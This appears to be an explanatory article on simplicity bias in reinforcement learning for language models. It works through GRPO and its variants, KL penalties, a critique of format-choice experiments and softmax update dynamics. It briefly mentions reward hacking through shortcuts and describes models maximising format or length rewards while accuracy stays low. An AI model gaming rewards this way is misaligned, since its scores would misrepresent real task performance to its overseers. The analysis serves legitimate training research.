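# Simplicity bias in reinforcement learning for language models: why easy ways of earning reward are learned before harder ones

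## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what "simple" can mean

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to arrive at a simpler solution when several fit its training signal. Researchers first described it in neural networks that learn from labelled examples. A similar pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from scores on its own outputs. Several kinds of output can earn the same reward, and the model tends to learn an easy kind before a harder one.

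A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers usually build one in stages, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning comes last, and it needs a way to score what the model writes but no example answers. For mathematics, the score often comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, from a set of tests. Researchers call such scores verifiable rewards.

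The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one complete output sampled during training. The reward normally comes only at the end of the rollout, so training has to use one number for every token in it.

### One training step

For example, a small model might answer the prompt "What is 137 × 46?" correctly about a quarter of the time. The trainer samples a group of eight rollouts. Some give only a number, while others first work out 137 × 40 = 5480 and 137 × 6 = 822 and then add the two. A checker gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that ends in the correct answer, 6302, and 0 to the rest. Suppose two of the eight are correct, one that gives only a number and one that shows the working.

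The oldest method for turning these scores into a change in the model is REINFORCE, which follows the gradient

∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a rollout, R(y) is its reward, π(y | x) is the probability the policy assigns to it, and J is the expected reward. Moving the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes y more probable. The baseline b might be the average reward. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy and, provided b does not depend on y, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The difference R(y) − b is called the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

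Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from the group itself:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. Like its predecessor PPO, it also clips the update to limit how far one batch can move a token's probability. The trainer then samples new rollouts from the updated model. Because the model trains on its own samples, a change in what it samples also changes what it can learn next.

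Real training runs repeat this process on a larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled outputs per question, or 512 rollouts. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for accuracy and one for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. On the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of correct single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

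Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that drops the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Their complaint was that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, since rewards on those questions hardly vary. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how much. With rewards of 0 or 1, and k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is

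σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

and the GRPO update for that prompt equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. Without the division the multiplier is σ². Both are largest when the group splits evenly. But a group of eight with a single success gets 66% of the even split's multiplier under GRPO and only 44% under Dr. GRPO.

When a group is unanimous, meaning every answer earns the same reward, σ = 0 and the model learns nothing from the group under either rule. Bay and Yearick calculated from the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Another variant, DAPO, discards such groups and samples more.

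Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much weight one prompt gets relative to another. Within a prompt, it rescales every rollout by the same factor, so it cannot by itself favour a bare number over a worked answer. The original version of GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which can favour the bare number. Liu and colleagues point out that this gives short correct answers larger updates than long correct ones. Each token of a correct four-token answer carries ten times the weight of each token in a correct forty-token answer. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions.

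### The KL penalty and pass@k

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy π from moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model that training started from. These runs maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. DeepSeek used a β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues set β to zero. They argue that the penalty is useful mainly because a learned reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, a limitation that a rule-based checker doesn't have.

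The penalty matters for simplicity because it is larger for kinds of output that the starting model rarely produces. Suppose the starting model writes bare numbers with probability p₀, and training makes it write only bare numbers without changing their relative probabilities. The divergence over whole outputs is then log(1/p₀), which is about 0.1 for p₀ = 90% and about 4.6 for p₀ = 1%. With β = 0.04, the penalty in the 1% case is about 0.18, which is noticeable but not prohibitive when the maximum reward is 1. With β = 0.001, it is close to zero.

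Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@8 of 34%, so 66% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer to reinforce. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to check whether models could find any rewarded answers before training, and all the models they tested could. Pass@k also helps to distinguish new abilities from more frequent use of existing ones. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not pass@k, which suggests that training mostly raised the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce. Researchers dispute whether this holds in general.

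### Two routes to one reward, and two kinds of prompt

In the multiplication example the two correct rollouts receive the same advantage, +1.73, although one is a bare number and the other shows its working. They belong to different routes, a route being a family of outputs that earn the reward in the same way. The advantage contains no term for the route. Yet after some hundreds of steps the policy may take one of the two almost every time, and the question is why it should so often be the easier one. (A route that earns reward without the behaviour the designer wanted is a shortcut, and training that exploits one is reward hacking. A shortcut need not be the easiest route.)

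"Easy" can also describe a prompt that the model needs fewer steps to answer correctly. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. The models learned the problems with fewer digits first, although nobody scheduled the problems by difficulty. This pattern is easy to confuse with the choice between a bare number and a worked answer, where the prompt stays the same and "easy" describes the route the model takes.

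The two patterns can appear in the same run, but only one involves competition. On a single prompt, the probabilities of the routes add up to at most one, so a gain for bare numbers takes probability from worked answers, and a route can disappear. Success on two-digit products takes no probability from success on five-digit ones, and may even help, since both use the same skill. Huang and colleagues found that progress on easier problems can make slightly harder ones learnable. So a curve that shows easy problems improving first is not evidence that the model will drop a harder route when an easier one earns the same reward.

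### Simplicity bias in supervised learning

Researchers studied simplicity bias before applying the idea to language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) traces this line of work to two 2019 studies that explained the bias differently. One found that networks trained by gradient descent learn increasingly complex functions, starting with something close to a linear rule. The other attributed the bias to the networks themselves, because far more of their parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. In that explanation, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews, the bias exists before training.

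In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that the bias can hurt a network, though researchers had at first thought it helpful because simple rules tend to carry over to new data. They found earlier uses of "simple" vague, so they measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows, with fewer pieces meaning simpler. They then built data in which every coordinate predicted the label perfectly, but one separated the classes with a single cut while each of the others needed several. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the trained network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The network still relied on the simple coordinate when added noise made it a worse predictor than the complex ones.

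Models do not always learn the simple rule, though. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using sentences on which two rules gave the same result: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main auxiliary verb. When the training data had no clauses embedded in the middle of sentences, none of the 50 runs learned the main-auxiliary rule. When the models also had to copy statements that contained such clauses, most runs learned it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour whatever patterns occur most often in the data, not simplicity itself, and that the frequent patterns merely happen to be simple.

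That doubt is stronger in reinforcement learning. In Shah and colleagues' data, every example contained both the simple feature and the complex ones, so the network had equal access to all of them. But a policy can't learn from a route to reward until it samples it, so its learning depends on how often it samples each route.

### Five meanings of "simple"

Writers on reinforcement learning use "simple" or "easy" in at least five senses, and the multiplication prompt is enough to separate them.

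1. A route is simple if the model already samples it often, that is, if it has a high initial rate. One can measure this before training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, drew 10,000 samples per model and found a chosen film quotation in 3.52% of the outputs of one open model, Qwen2-7B, and in 0.48% of those of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The rate is as much a fact about the model as about the route. A model tuned for brief replies may answer 137 × 46 with a bare number nine times in ten, and a model that has learned from worked solutions may do the reverse.

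2. A route is simple if it takes few tokens. By this measure the bare number wins whatever the model. Length and initial rate often point the same way, which makes results hard to read. In *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), GRPO shrank the written reasoning of an audio model from 62.6 words to 1.75, but that model had favoured brief answers from the start.

3. A route is simple if the reward imposes few format requirements on it. Suppose the checker wants the answer between one pair of tags and any reasoning between another. The bare number then has one condition to meet and the worked answer two. If the checker only looks for 6302 at the end, the two routes tie. This kind of simplicity belongs to the reward, and a designer can change it without touching the model.

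4. A route is simple if it depends on a feature that the model already represents clearly, meaning that one could read the feature off the model's internal activity with little effort. Shah and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hermann and colleagues on image networks, in which training increased reliance on task-relevant features that were partly readable even from an untrained network. A language model might represent 5480 and 822 clearly but not 6302, at least until it has written the first two down. The worked answer would then be the simpler route. For 12 × 12 it would probably be the bare number.

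5. A route is simple if the rule behind it has a short description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the length of the rule to the length of whatever data the rule leaves unexplained, and predict that learners move to more complex rules once there is enough data to repay the extra length. For one prompt, "write 6302" is shorter than any account of multiplication. For all 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number, a list of answers is enormous and the schoolbook procedure is short. The worked answer follows that procedure on the page. The bare number needs either the same procedure inside the network or a great deal of memorised arithmetic.

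For a model that has learned from worked solutions, then, the bare number is simpler in tokens and, under the two-tag checker, in format. The worked answer is simpler by initial rate, by description once there are many prompts, and very likely by representation. In practice, too, an answer can be simple in one sense but not another. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) ranked answer formats by their requirements and found that training reached the least demanding one only when the KL penalty was loose enough to let the policy move well away from its starting point.

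## Experiments that let the model choose its answer format

In the multiplication example, a bare number and a worked answer earned the same reward. Sanyal and colleagues set up similar training runs, in which they accepted several answer formats and recorded which one the model used as training went on. In these experiments, a format is "easy" if the reward places few requirements on it. An easy format may also be short, or already common in the starting model's output, and the experiments do not always separate these factors.

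They conclude that policy optimisation first learns the simplest behaviour that earns reward, whatever the model or algorithm, and call this the "Principle of Least Resistance". One of their four experiments is good evidence that a model can come to favour an easy format over a harder one when both earn the same reward. The other three support the principle less than they seem to, mostly for reasons visible in the paper's appendix.

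### Models, algorithms and rewards

Sanyal and colleagues trained open models of up to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen-2.5 7B and Gemma-3 4B, on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The problem sets included GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the larger, harder OpenR1-Math-220K. The researchers trained with GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++, and sampled five rollouts per prompt for GRPO and DAPO and one for REINFORCE++. Every run used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO and DAPO and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for REINFORCE++.

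Two of these settings affect how to read the results. The GRPO and DAPO runs used the Dr. GRPO loss, so the original GRPO's bias towards short correct answers cannot explain why their answers got shorter. Each group had only five rollouts, so a route that the model initially takes 1% of the time is missing from 95% of groups at the start of training.

The whole study was also small. A typical run took about 7.5 GPU-hours and the full set took about 200, which implies roughly 27 runs across all models, algorithms and experiments. Few of these could have been repeats with a different random seed.

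The reward was the sum of a correctness score and a format reward, which changed from one experiment to the next. A correct final answer, written in a LaTeX box so that a program could find it, earned +3. A wrong answer, or one the program could not read, earned −5.

### Free choice between thinking first and answering directly

In the first experiment the format reward accepted two layouts. The model could put reasoning between think tags and its answer between answer tags, alternating between the two if it liked, or it could use answer tags alone. Either layout earned +3, and anything else earned −4. If one simply adds the two parts, four totals are possible:

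| | Accepted format | Any other format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +6 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | −9 |

The format reward is the same for both layouts, while the correctness reward should favour whichever leads to more correct answers. Sanyal and colleagues found that, across models and algorithms, the policy dropped the think tags and settled on answer tags alone.

The baseline for these runs was a strict format that required the model to think before answering. Accuracy was usually lower when the model could choose its format. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 92.4% on GSM8K with the strict format and 85.5% when it could choose, nearly doubling its error rate. Gemma-3 4B, however, did not lose accuracy.

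The policy seems to have settled on the simpler layout even though it earned less reward. A policy that always meets the format and is correct with probability a earns 8a − 2 on average, which is 5.39 at 92.4% accuracy and 4.84 at 85.5%. If the think-first layout would also have reached 92.4% in the permissive run, then abandoning it lost the policy about 0.55 of reward per answer, and a learner that compared the two layouts fairly would have kept it.

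But the strict and permissive runs differed in their prompts as well as their rewards. The strict prompt told the model to always think first. The permissive prompt told it that it could think if it was "not comfortable answering the question", and otherwise left the choice open. This wording presents thinking as a fallback for when the model is in doubt, so it is hard to agree with Sanyal and colleagues that it is neutral. Most grade-school word problems give a 7-billion-parameter model little reason to use that fallback. Before training, the model may well have used answer tags alone much more often than think tags. Sanyal and colleagues do not report how often the untrained model used each format, or how accurate it was under each prompt. Without those figures, the seven-point gap shows only the combined effect of the prompt and the reward.

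It is also unclear whether the model learned to discard explicit reasoning, as Sanyal and colleagues say it did. They print three sample problems with an answer from each kind of run, and two of the permissive-run answers contain reasoning inside the answer tags. In a problem about the speeds of a ship and a river, the permissive answer assigns a symbol to the ship's speed, works from there, and arrives at 10 and 2 km/h. The correct speeds are 10 and 4, which the strict run found. In a problem about the angle that a chord makes at the centre of a circle, the permissive answer starts with the circle's area and arrives at 65.427 degrees, but the correct value is 124.806. The third permissive answer, to a problem about four boys who buy a boat, is just the number 10, and the correct answer is 13.

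In two of the three samples, the reasoning moved to a different pair of tags, so counting think tags doesn't reliably measure how much a model reasons. Three samples can't show how common this was, and the reasoning that moved may have become shorter or worse, which would explain the lost accuracy. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a paper about models that go on reasoning when told not to, describes six test settings. In the strictest one, the tester writes the beginning of the answer, up to the opening brace of the box, and the model continues from there, so it can't write out any reasoning before answering. Applying this test to the policies from the permissive runs would show how much of their 85.5% depended on working inside the answer tags.

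### Three nested formats

For the second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues defined three formats, each adding a requirement to the previous one. The easy format required a boxed answer anywhere in the output. The medium format required the box to be inside answer tags. The hard format required the output to start with a block of think tags, followed immediately by answer tags containing the box. An output earned a reward for each format it satisfied, and all three rewards were equal.

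The reward for the easy format rose first and levelled off within 200 to 300 steps. The reward for the medium format began to climb steeply only as the easy one flattened, and the reward for the hard format rose last. The order was the same in all six plots. The researchers take this as definitive evidence for their principle and compare the optimiser to a short-sighted agent that picks the lowest-hanging fruit.

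However, the order could not have been different. Any output that meets the hard format has a box inside answer tags, so it also meets the medium format, and any output with a box meets the easy one. At every step, the share of outputs that meet the easy format is therefore at least as large as the share that meet the medium format, which is at least as large as the share that meet the hard one. With equal rewards and equal penalties, the three average rewards must follow the same order, so the easy curve will reach any given height no later than the others. This would be true even if the learner had no bias of any kind or preferred the hard format.

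Logic does not determine the size of the gaps between the curves. If the policy had gone straight to the hard format, all three curves would have risen together. In these runs they rose one after another, and the medium curve did not rise until the easy one had nearly leveled off. This is a real observation about training, though a weaker one. The boxed format may have come first simply because many open models already box their final answers to mathematics problems, while few write think and answer tags unless trained to.

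The box has another advantage, because the checker can credit a correct answer only if it finds one in a box. The appendix describes all the experiments as combining correctness and format rewards. If that applies here, boxing a correct answer earned 8 points of correctness reward on top of the format reward, while neither pair of tags added any. The box, the easy format, would then have been worth more than the tags even when all three format rewards were equal.

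The nested design also doesn't make the model choose between routes, as the multiplication example does. A model that has learned to use the box earns more by adding tags around it, because an output in the hard format collects all three rewards and a bare box collects only one. Learning the easier formats first is therefore compatible with learning the hardest one eventually, and the models did learn it. Sanyal and colleagues write in their introduction that the hardest format was never learned, but in their results they report that it was learned last, with its reward rising once the models had made substantial progress on the medium one.

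### Raising the reward for the hard format

The third experiment kept the nested formats but changed their rewards to 1 for the easy format, 2 for the medium and 4 for the hard. Sanyal and colleagues wanted to see whether a large enough incentive could reverse the order in which the model learned the formats.

The appendix gives a different ratio. An output that missed a format lost 4 points for it, whichever format it was, and this penalty shrinks the relative differences:

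| Format | Reward if met | Reward if missed | Gain from meeting it | Total if this is the hardest format met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | −12 |
| Easy | +1 | −4 | 5 | −7 |
| Medium | +2 | −4 | 6 | −1 |
| Hard | +4 | −4 | 8 | +7 |

A policy gradient responds to the gain from meeting a format, and that gain was 1.6 times as large for the hard format as for the easy one. If the correctness reward was also running, the easy format, a boxed answer, gained 5 points plus 8 times the model's accuracy, which was more than the hard format gained once accuracy passed 37.5%. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a fourfold incentive can overcome simplicity bias, because the difference in gain was never fourfold.

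The incentive still changed how the model learned the harder formats. The model again learned the easy format first and made little progress on the others for the first 150 to 200 steps. The medium and hard rewards then rose almost together, whereas the medium reward had previously risen first. Because every hard output also counts as medium, this means that nearly every output that gained answer tags also gained think tags. The policy seems to have skipped the stage of using answer tags alone, the format that prevailed in the free-choice experiment. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the large reward for the hard format also drove up the medium reward.

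In the weighted experiment, the model learned the think-then-answer format, but late. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, in which the collapse to a simple format persists even when the think-then-answer format carries up to four times the weight. A bonus on a rare format has no effect until the policy samples that format, which would be enough to cause such a delay.

Nested rewards give partial credit. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that rewarding partly correct outputs can hold training back if the starting model is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Probability then collects on the partly correct outputs. It didn't stay there in the nested runs, where the models moved on from the box to the tags. Sanyal and colleagues do not give the initial rate of each format, so it is unclear whether their models started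 out noticeably more likely to produce the partly correct format.

### Three formats that exclude one another

The fourth experiment is the best of the set. Sanyal and colleagues saw that in a nested design the model might be learning a shared skill before building on it, so they rewrote the formats so that no output could satisfy two at once. In the new easy format, the output must end immediately after the boxed answer. In the medium format, the whole output is a single answer block with the box at its end. In the hard format, the output is a think block followed immediately by an answer block, again with the box at the end. All three formats earned the same reward.

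The policy converged on the easy format in every run, with every model and algorithm. The rewards for the other two formats stayed at their starting values throughout training.

The objections to the nested design don't apply here, because the formats compete, earn equal reward, and are not defined in a way that forces the easy one to win. The strict prompt instructed the model to think between think tags, then answer between answer tags, with the box inside the answer. The winning format does not follow that instruction. If the prompt had any influence on what the model sampled at first, it should have favored the hard format, yet the easy one still won. Explaining the results by which format was already common therefore requires assuming that these models, though explicitly told to use the tags, still produced more outputs ending in a bare box than outputs in the tagged format.

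That is possible because of how the appendix defines the hard format. Its pattern allows nothing between the closing think tag and the opening answer tag, so an output with a space or line break there does not count. Models commonly put one there. The paper's own sample outputs from the strict runs are printed with a space there, and they would fail too unless typesetting added it. The pattern also requires at least one character between the opening answer tag and the box. A model that followed the prompt exactly and put only the boxed answer between its answer tags would earn no more than one that ignored the prompt.

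So the hard format may hardly ever have been sampled, which would explain the flat curves. Sanyal and colleagues write that the reward on these paths "is never explored". They interpret this as a preference of the optimiser, but the results can't show a preference if the hard format was never rewarded during training. Distinguishing a preference from a lack of sampling would require the share of outputs that matched each pattern before the first update, which is missing.

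The hard format in the nested experiments also allowed no space between the tags, and the models learned it, so they are evidently able to write the tags that way. In those runs, a nearly correct output still earned some reward for its box and its answer tags. In the exclusive-choice runs, an output that was perfect except for one space earned nothing for the attempt, and the models ignored the hard format even though only these runs used a prompt that asked for it. This suggests that a lack of exploration was a large part of the reason, but the evidence is not conclusive because the exclusive-choice pattern was also slightly stricter in other ways.

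The easy format accepts any text before the box, including a page of step-by-step working, so a policy that converged on it could have kept reasoning. A textbook solution to a mathematics problem qualifies if the result is boxed at the end. A model trained on many such solutions would already produce this format often at the start of reinforcement learning, and the format also has fewer requirements. The experiment does not separate these two explanations for the outcome.

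Two slips in the write-up also make the result harder to check. According to the main text, an output earns zero reward for any format it does not match, but the curves for the medium and hard formats are negative, so the actual runs must have included a penalty. The plots for this experiment also have the caption from the weighted experiment, including its fourfold reward. Neither slip overturns the finding. A penalty that applied equally to every format would leave the choice fair, but readers cannot be certain which rewards produced the curves.

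### How far the policy had to move

Sanyal and colleagues then tested whether the KL penalty controls the shortcut. They used the free-choice reward again and trained two policies that differed only in the penalty's coefficient β (0.1 and 0.3). The policy with the smaller penalty moved further from its starting point, earned more reward and wrote shorter outputs. They conclude that a policy must be free to diverge from its starting point to find the shortcut.

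They also show a single run in which the change was abrupt. At around step 600 the KL divergence rose sharply, and immediately afterward the reward surged and the outputs became much shorter. They argue that the surge came from the format reward and not from better answers, citing the lower final accuracy of the permissive runs.

The sharp rise in KL divergence suggests that the final behaviour was rare at first, which is a problem for the simplest version of the idea that training amplifies what is already common. If the starting model had used answer tags alone in 90% of its outputs, moving to 100% would hardly have raised the divergence, and there would have been no new behaviour to find at step 600. But the idea could still hold if answer tags alone were rare and think-then-answer outputs were rarer still, say 2% against 0.1%. Training would then have had to change the model a lot to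 reach either format, and would probably have reached the more common one first. This version depends on how common each format was relative to the other, which the KL divergence does not measure.

The comparison between the two values of β is weaker evidence than the abrupt change. It lasted about 250 steps, less than half as long as the other run took to reach its turning point. Average rewards ranged from about −8 to −4. A wrong answer in an accepted format earns −2, so even the better policy did worse on average than a model that always gives well-formatted wrong answers. If the plotted reward is the plain sum of the two parts, an average of −4 means that at most 71% of outputs met the format. The outputs were 400 to 800 tokens long, far longer than a bare answer. By these figures, the looser policy was still learning to use the tags, although Sanyal and colleagues describe it as having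 converged on a minimal-length shortcut.

The larger penalty also doesn't seem to have ruled out the shortcut. Meeting the format earned 7 points. At β = 0.3, switching entirely to a way of meeting it that the model initially used in 1% of outputs would incur a penalty of about 1.4 points, and the penalty would be 4.1 points if the initial rate were one in a million. (This comparison assumes that the rewards enter the objective unscaled, as they do under Dr. GRPO.) The policy trained with the larger penalty would therefore still have gained on balance by adopting an accepted format, and may only have been slower to do so. A run of several thousand steps at β = 0.3 would show whether it eventually does.

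The run with the smaller penalty would be expected to diverge more from the starting model, because a smaller penalty lets a policy move further whatever it is learning. Linking the movement to the shortcut in particular would require a comparison with a policy trained on the strict think-then-answer format under the same two penalties. If that policy also needed the smaller penalty to learn its format, then learning any new format would require moving further from the starting model, and the distance would have little to do with simplicity.

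### Other experiments with several rewards or formats

The closest relatives of these experiments were built for other purposes, and they do not all point the same way.

*GDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO for training on several rewards at once, supports the idea that an easy reward can crowd out a hard one. It used a hard reward for correct answers and an easy one for staying within a length limit. With equal weights on the two, the model often maximised the length reward at the expense of correctness. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct stopped the model from rapidly shortening its outputs early in training and helped to avoid the large drops in correctness. Sanyal and colleagues instead added the format and correctness rewards together, so a policy could earn 7 points for a well-formatted answer even if it was wrong.

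*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, treats this as a standard failure. The format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, because the model can put a number in a box but cannot yet solve the problems. This explanation doesn't require a preference for simplicity, since the format reward is the only one the model can earn. It fits hard problem sets better than it fits GSM8K, where Qwen-2.5 7B answered most questions correctly in both conditions.

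The clearest contrary result comes from *ARM* (2025), which started training from a model that had already learned four answer formats by supervised fine-tuning: a direct answer, a short chain of reasoning, a piece of code and a long chain of reasoning. Under plain GRPO, the model ended up using the long chain, the least simple format by length, on every task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes this to a reward that depended only on accuracy, which made the most accurate format more and more frequent until it displaced the rest. The model in the free-choice experiment also settled on a single format, but one at the simple end of the scale.

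Two differences might account for the disagreement. First, the fine-tuning in *ARM* ensured that the model could sample the long format, whereas nobody knows how often the models of Sanyal and colleagues used think tags at the start. Second, *ARM* treats a direct answer and a short chain of reasoning as separate formats, while an answer-only output in the other study could contain any amount of reasoning. Dropping the think tags may therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly in many cases, less than dropping the reasoning itself usually does.

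In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) came closest to controlling how often the model used each format at the start of reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on paired long and short responses to the same questions, to make it about equally likely to produce either. The first token of each response marked its mode, short or long. During reinforcement learning, a correct short response earned 1, a correct long one slightly less, and a wrong response of either kind −1. With plain GRPO, the model still collapsed to a single mode early in training.

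Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by length, which gives the single token that chooses the mode less weight in a longer response. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the reasoning model they started from averaged 5,675 tokens per response, and a short-answer model averaged 721. At those lengths, the token that selects a long response gets about an eighth of the weight of the token that selects a short one. When they gave this token a fixed weight that doesn't depend on length, the collapse went away.

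So a balanced start does not guarantee that both modes survive, and a detail of the algorithm can determine which one does. Division by length cannot explain the collapse in the free-choice experiment, at least under GRPO and DAPO, because Sanyal and colleagues had removed it.

With the corrected loss, the *Thinkless* model still used both modes, although the reward slightly favoured the short one. It used long reasoning on all AIME problems, 52% of MATH-500 and 13% of GSM8K. On GSM8K it scored 84.2%, against 83.5% for the original model, which always reasoned at length, while using a third as many tokens. Its GSM8K outputs still averaged 624 tokens, so the short mode in this experiment also left room for intermediate steps.

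## Why updates favour the route that is already common

In the exclusive-choice experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, three formats earned the same reward, and every run ended on the same one. A training method can produce that result without favouring simplicity itself, because it raises a route's score in proportion to how often the policy already takes that route. In this section, "easy" means common before training, or having a high initial rate. The equations below do not include an output's length or format.

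### The update rule

The simplest model treats the policy as a single choice among routes. Each route i has a score z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If route i earns reward r_i, the expected reward is J = Σ_k p_k r_k. Raising z_i increases log p_i at the rate 1 − p_i and reduces the log-probability of every other route at the rate p_i. Adding up these effects on J gives the gradient, and gradient ascent moves each score along it:

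dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

Here r̄ is the policy's mean reward, and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The bracket is the route's advantage, and the whole product is its update signal. Since log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j, the log-odds of two routes change by the difference between their update signals:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i (r_i − r̄) − p_j (r_j − r̄)

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive this equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and use it to explain why trained policies concentrate on a few of the outcomes that earn reward. The equation includes the factor p_i because training reinforces sampled rollouts, and more of those rollouts take a common route.

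The model gives each route one score, which assumes that reinforcing one output on a route makes all the others on it more likely too. If every output instead had its own score and all outputs started equally likely, rewarded outputs would all gain at the same rate, and the odds between two equally rewarded routes would never change. A language model is somewhere between these extremes, since outputs on the same route use many of the same parameters and often begin with the same tokens.

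Sinha and colleagues tested a case of this kind in a small grid world. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Many paths share moves, so reinforcing one path affects others that overlap with it. A policy trained with GRPO reached both end points early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, even with a bonus for keeping its choices random.

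### A worked example

Suppose a policy takes an easy route with probability 0.2 and a hard one with probability 0.002, and otherwise fails. A failure earns 0 and the easy route earns 1. The table shows the update signals at the start of training for three rewards on the hard route.

| Reward for hard route | Mean reward | Easy route's signal | Hard route's signal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.0016 | 100 |
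| 4 | 0.208 | 0.158 | 0.0076 | 21 |
| 67 | 0.334 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 1 |

With equal rewards, both routes have an advantage of 0.798, so the ratio of their signals equals the ratio of their probabilities. Out of 1,000 rollouts, about 200 push up the easy route and 2 push up the hard one. A reward of 4 raises the hard route's advantage to 3.792, but its signal is still about 21 times smaller than the easy route's. The signals are equal only when the hard route's reward is about 67 times the easy route's. This is consistent with the weighted-format runs, where a larger reward for the hard format did not stop the easy one from being learned first.

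Although the hard route gets a smaller signal, with equal rewards its probability at first rises slightly, from 0.2% to about 0.25%, because training makes failures less likely and both routes gain some of the probability that failures lose. This assumes that failure is a single outcome. If there were five or more equally common kinds of failure, each with its own score, the hard route would lose probability from the first step.

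### Where training ends when the rewards are equal

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy producing only correct outputs maximises the expected reward, whether it always gives the same correct output or spreads its probability over all of them. The objective therefore does not favour the easy route, but the updates that lead to the maximum do, by an amount that can be calculated.

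When the rewards are equal, the two scores rise in the ratio p_easy / p_hard, which equals exp(z_easy − z_hard). It follows that the quantity

exp(−z_hard) − exp(−z_easy)

stays constant throughout training. If the initial scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, it equals 1/0.002 − 1/0.2 = 495. The easy route's score grows without limit, so exp(−z_easy) shrinks from 5 towards 0, and exp(−z_hard) can fall only from 500 to 495. However long training continues, the hard route's score rises by no more than about 0.01.

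The odds therefore keep growing, but more and more slowly. All the update signals add up to zero, so the sum of the three scores is constant. Once z_hard has almost stopped moving, the failure score must fall as fast as z_easy rises, and the probability of failure shrinks like exp(−2 z_easy). With equal rewards, the advantage of a success is exactly the probability of failure. So late in training

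dz_easy/dt ≈ c · exp(−2 z_easy), which gives exp(z_easy) ≈ √(2ct)

for some constant c, and the odds of the easy route against the hard one grow as the square root of time. Solving the equations for the worked example gives these values:

| Training time t | Failures | Hard route | Odds, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 0.20% | 100 |
| 10 | 9.7% | 0.15% | 600 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 2,700 |
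| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.011% | 8,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% | 28,000 |

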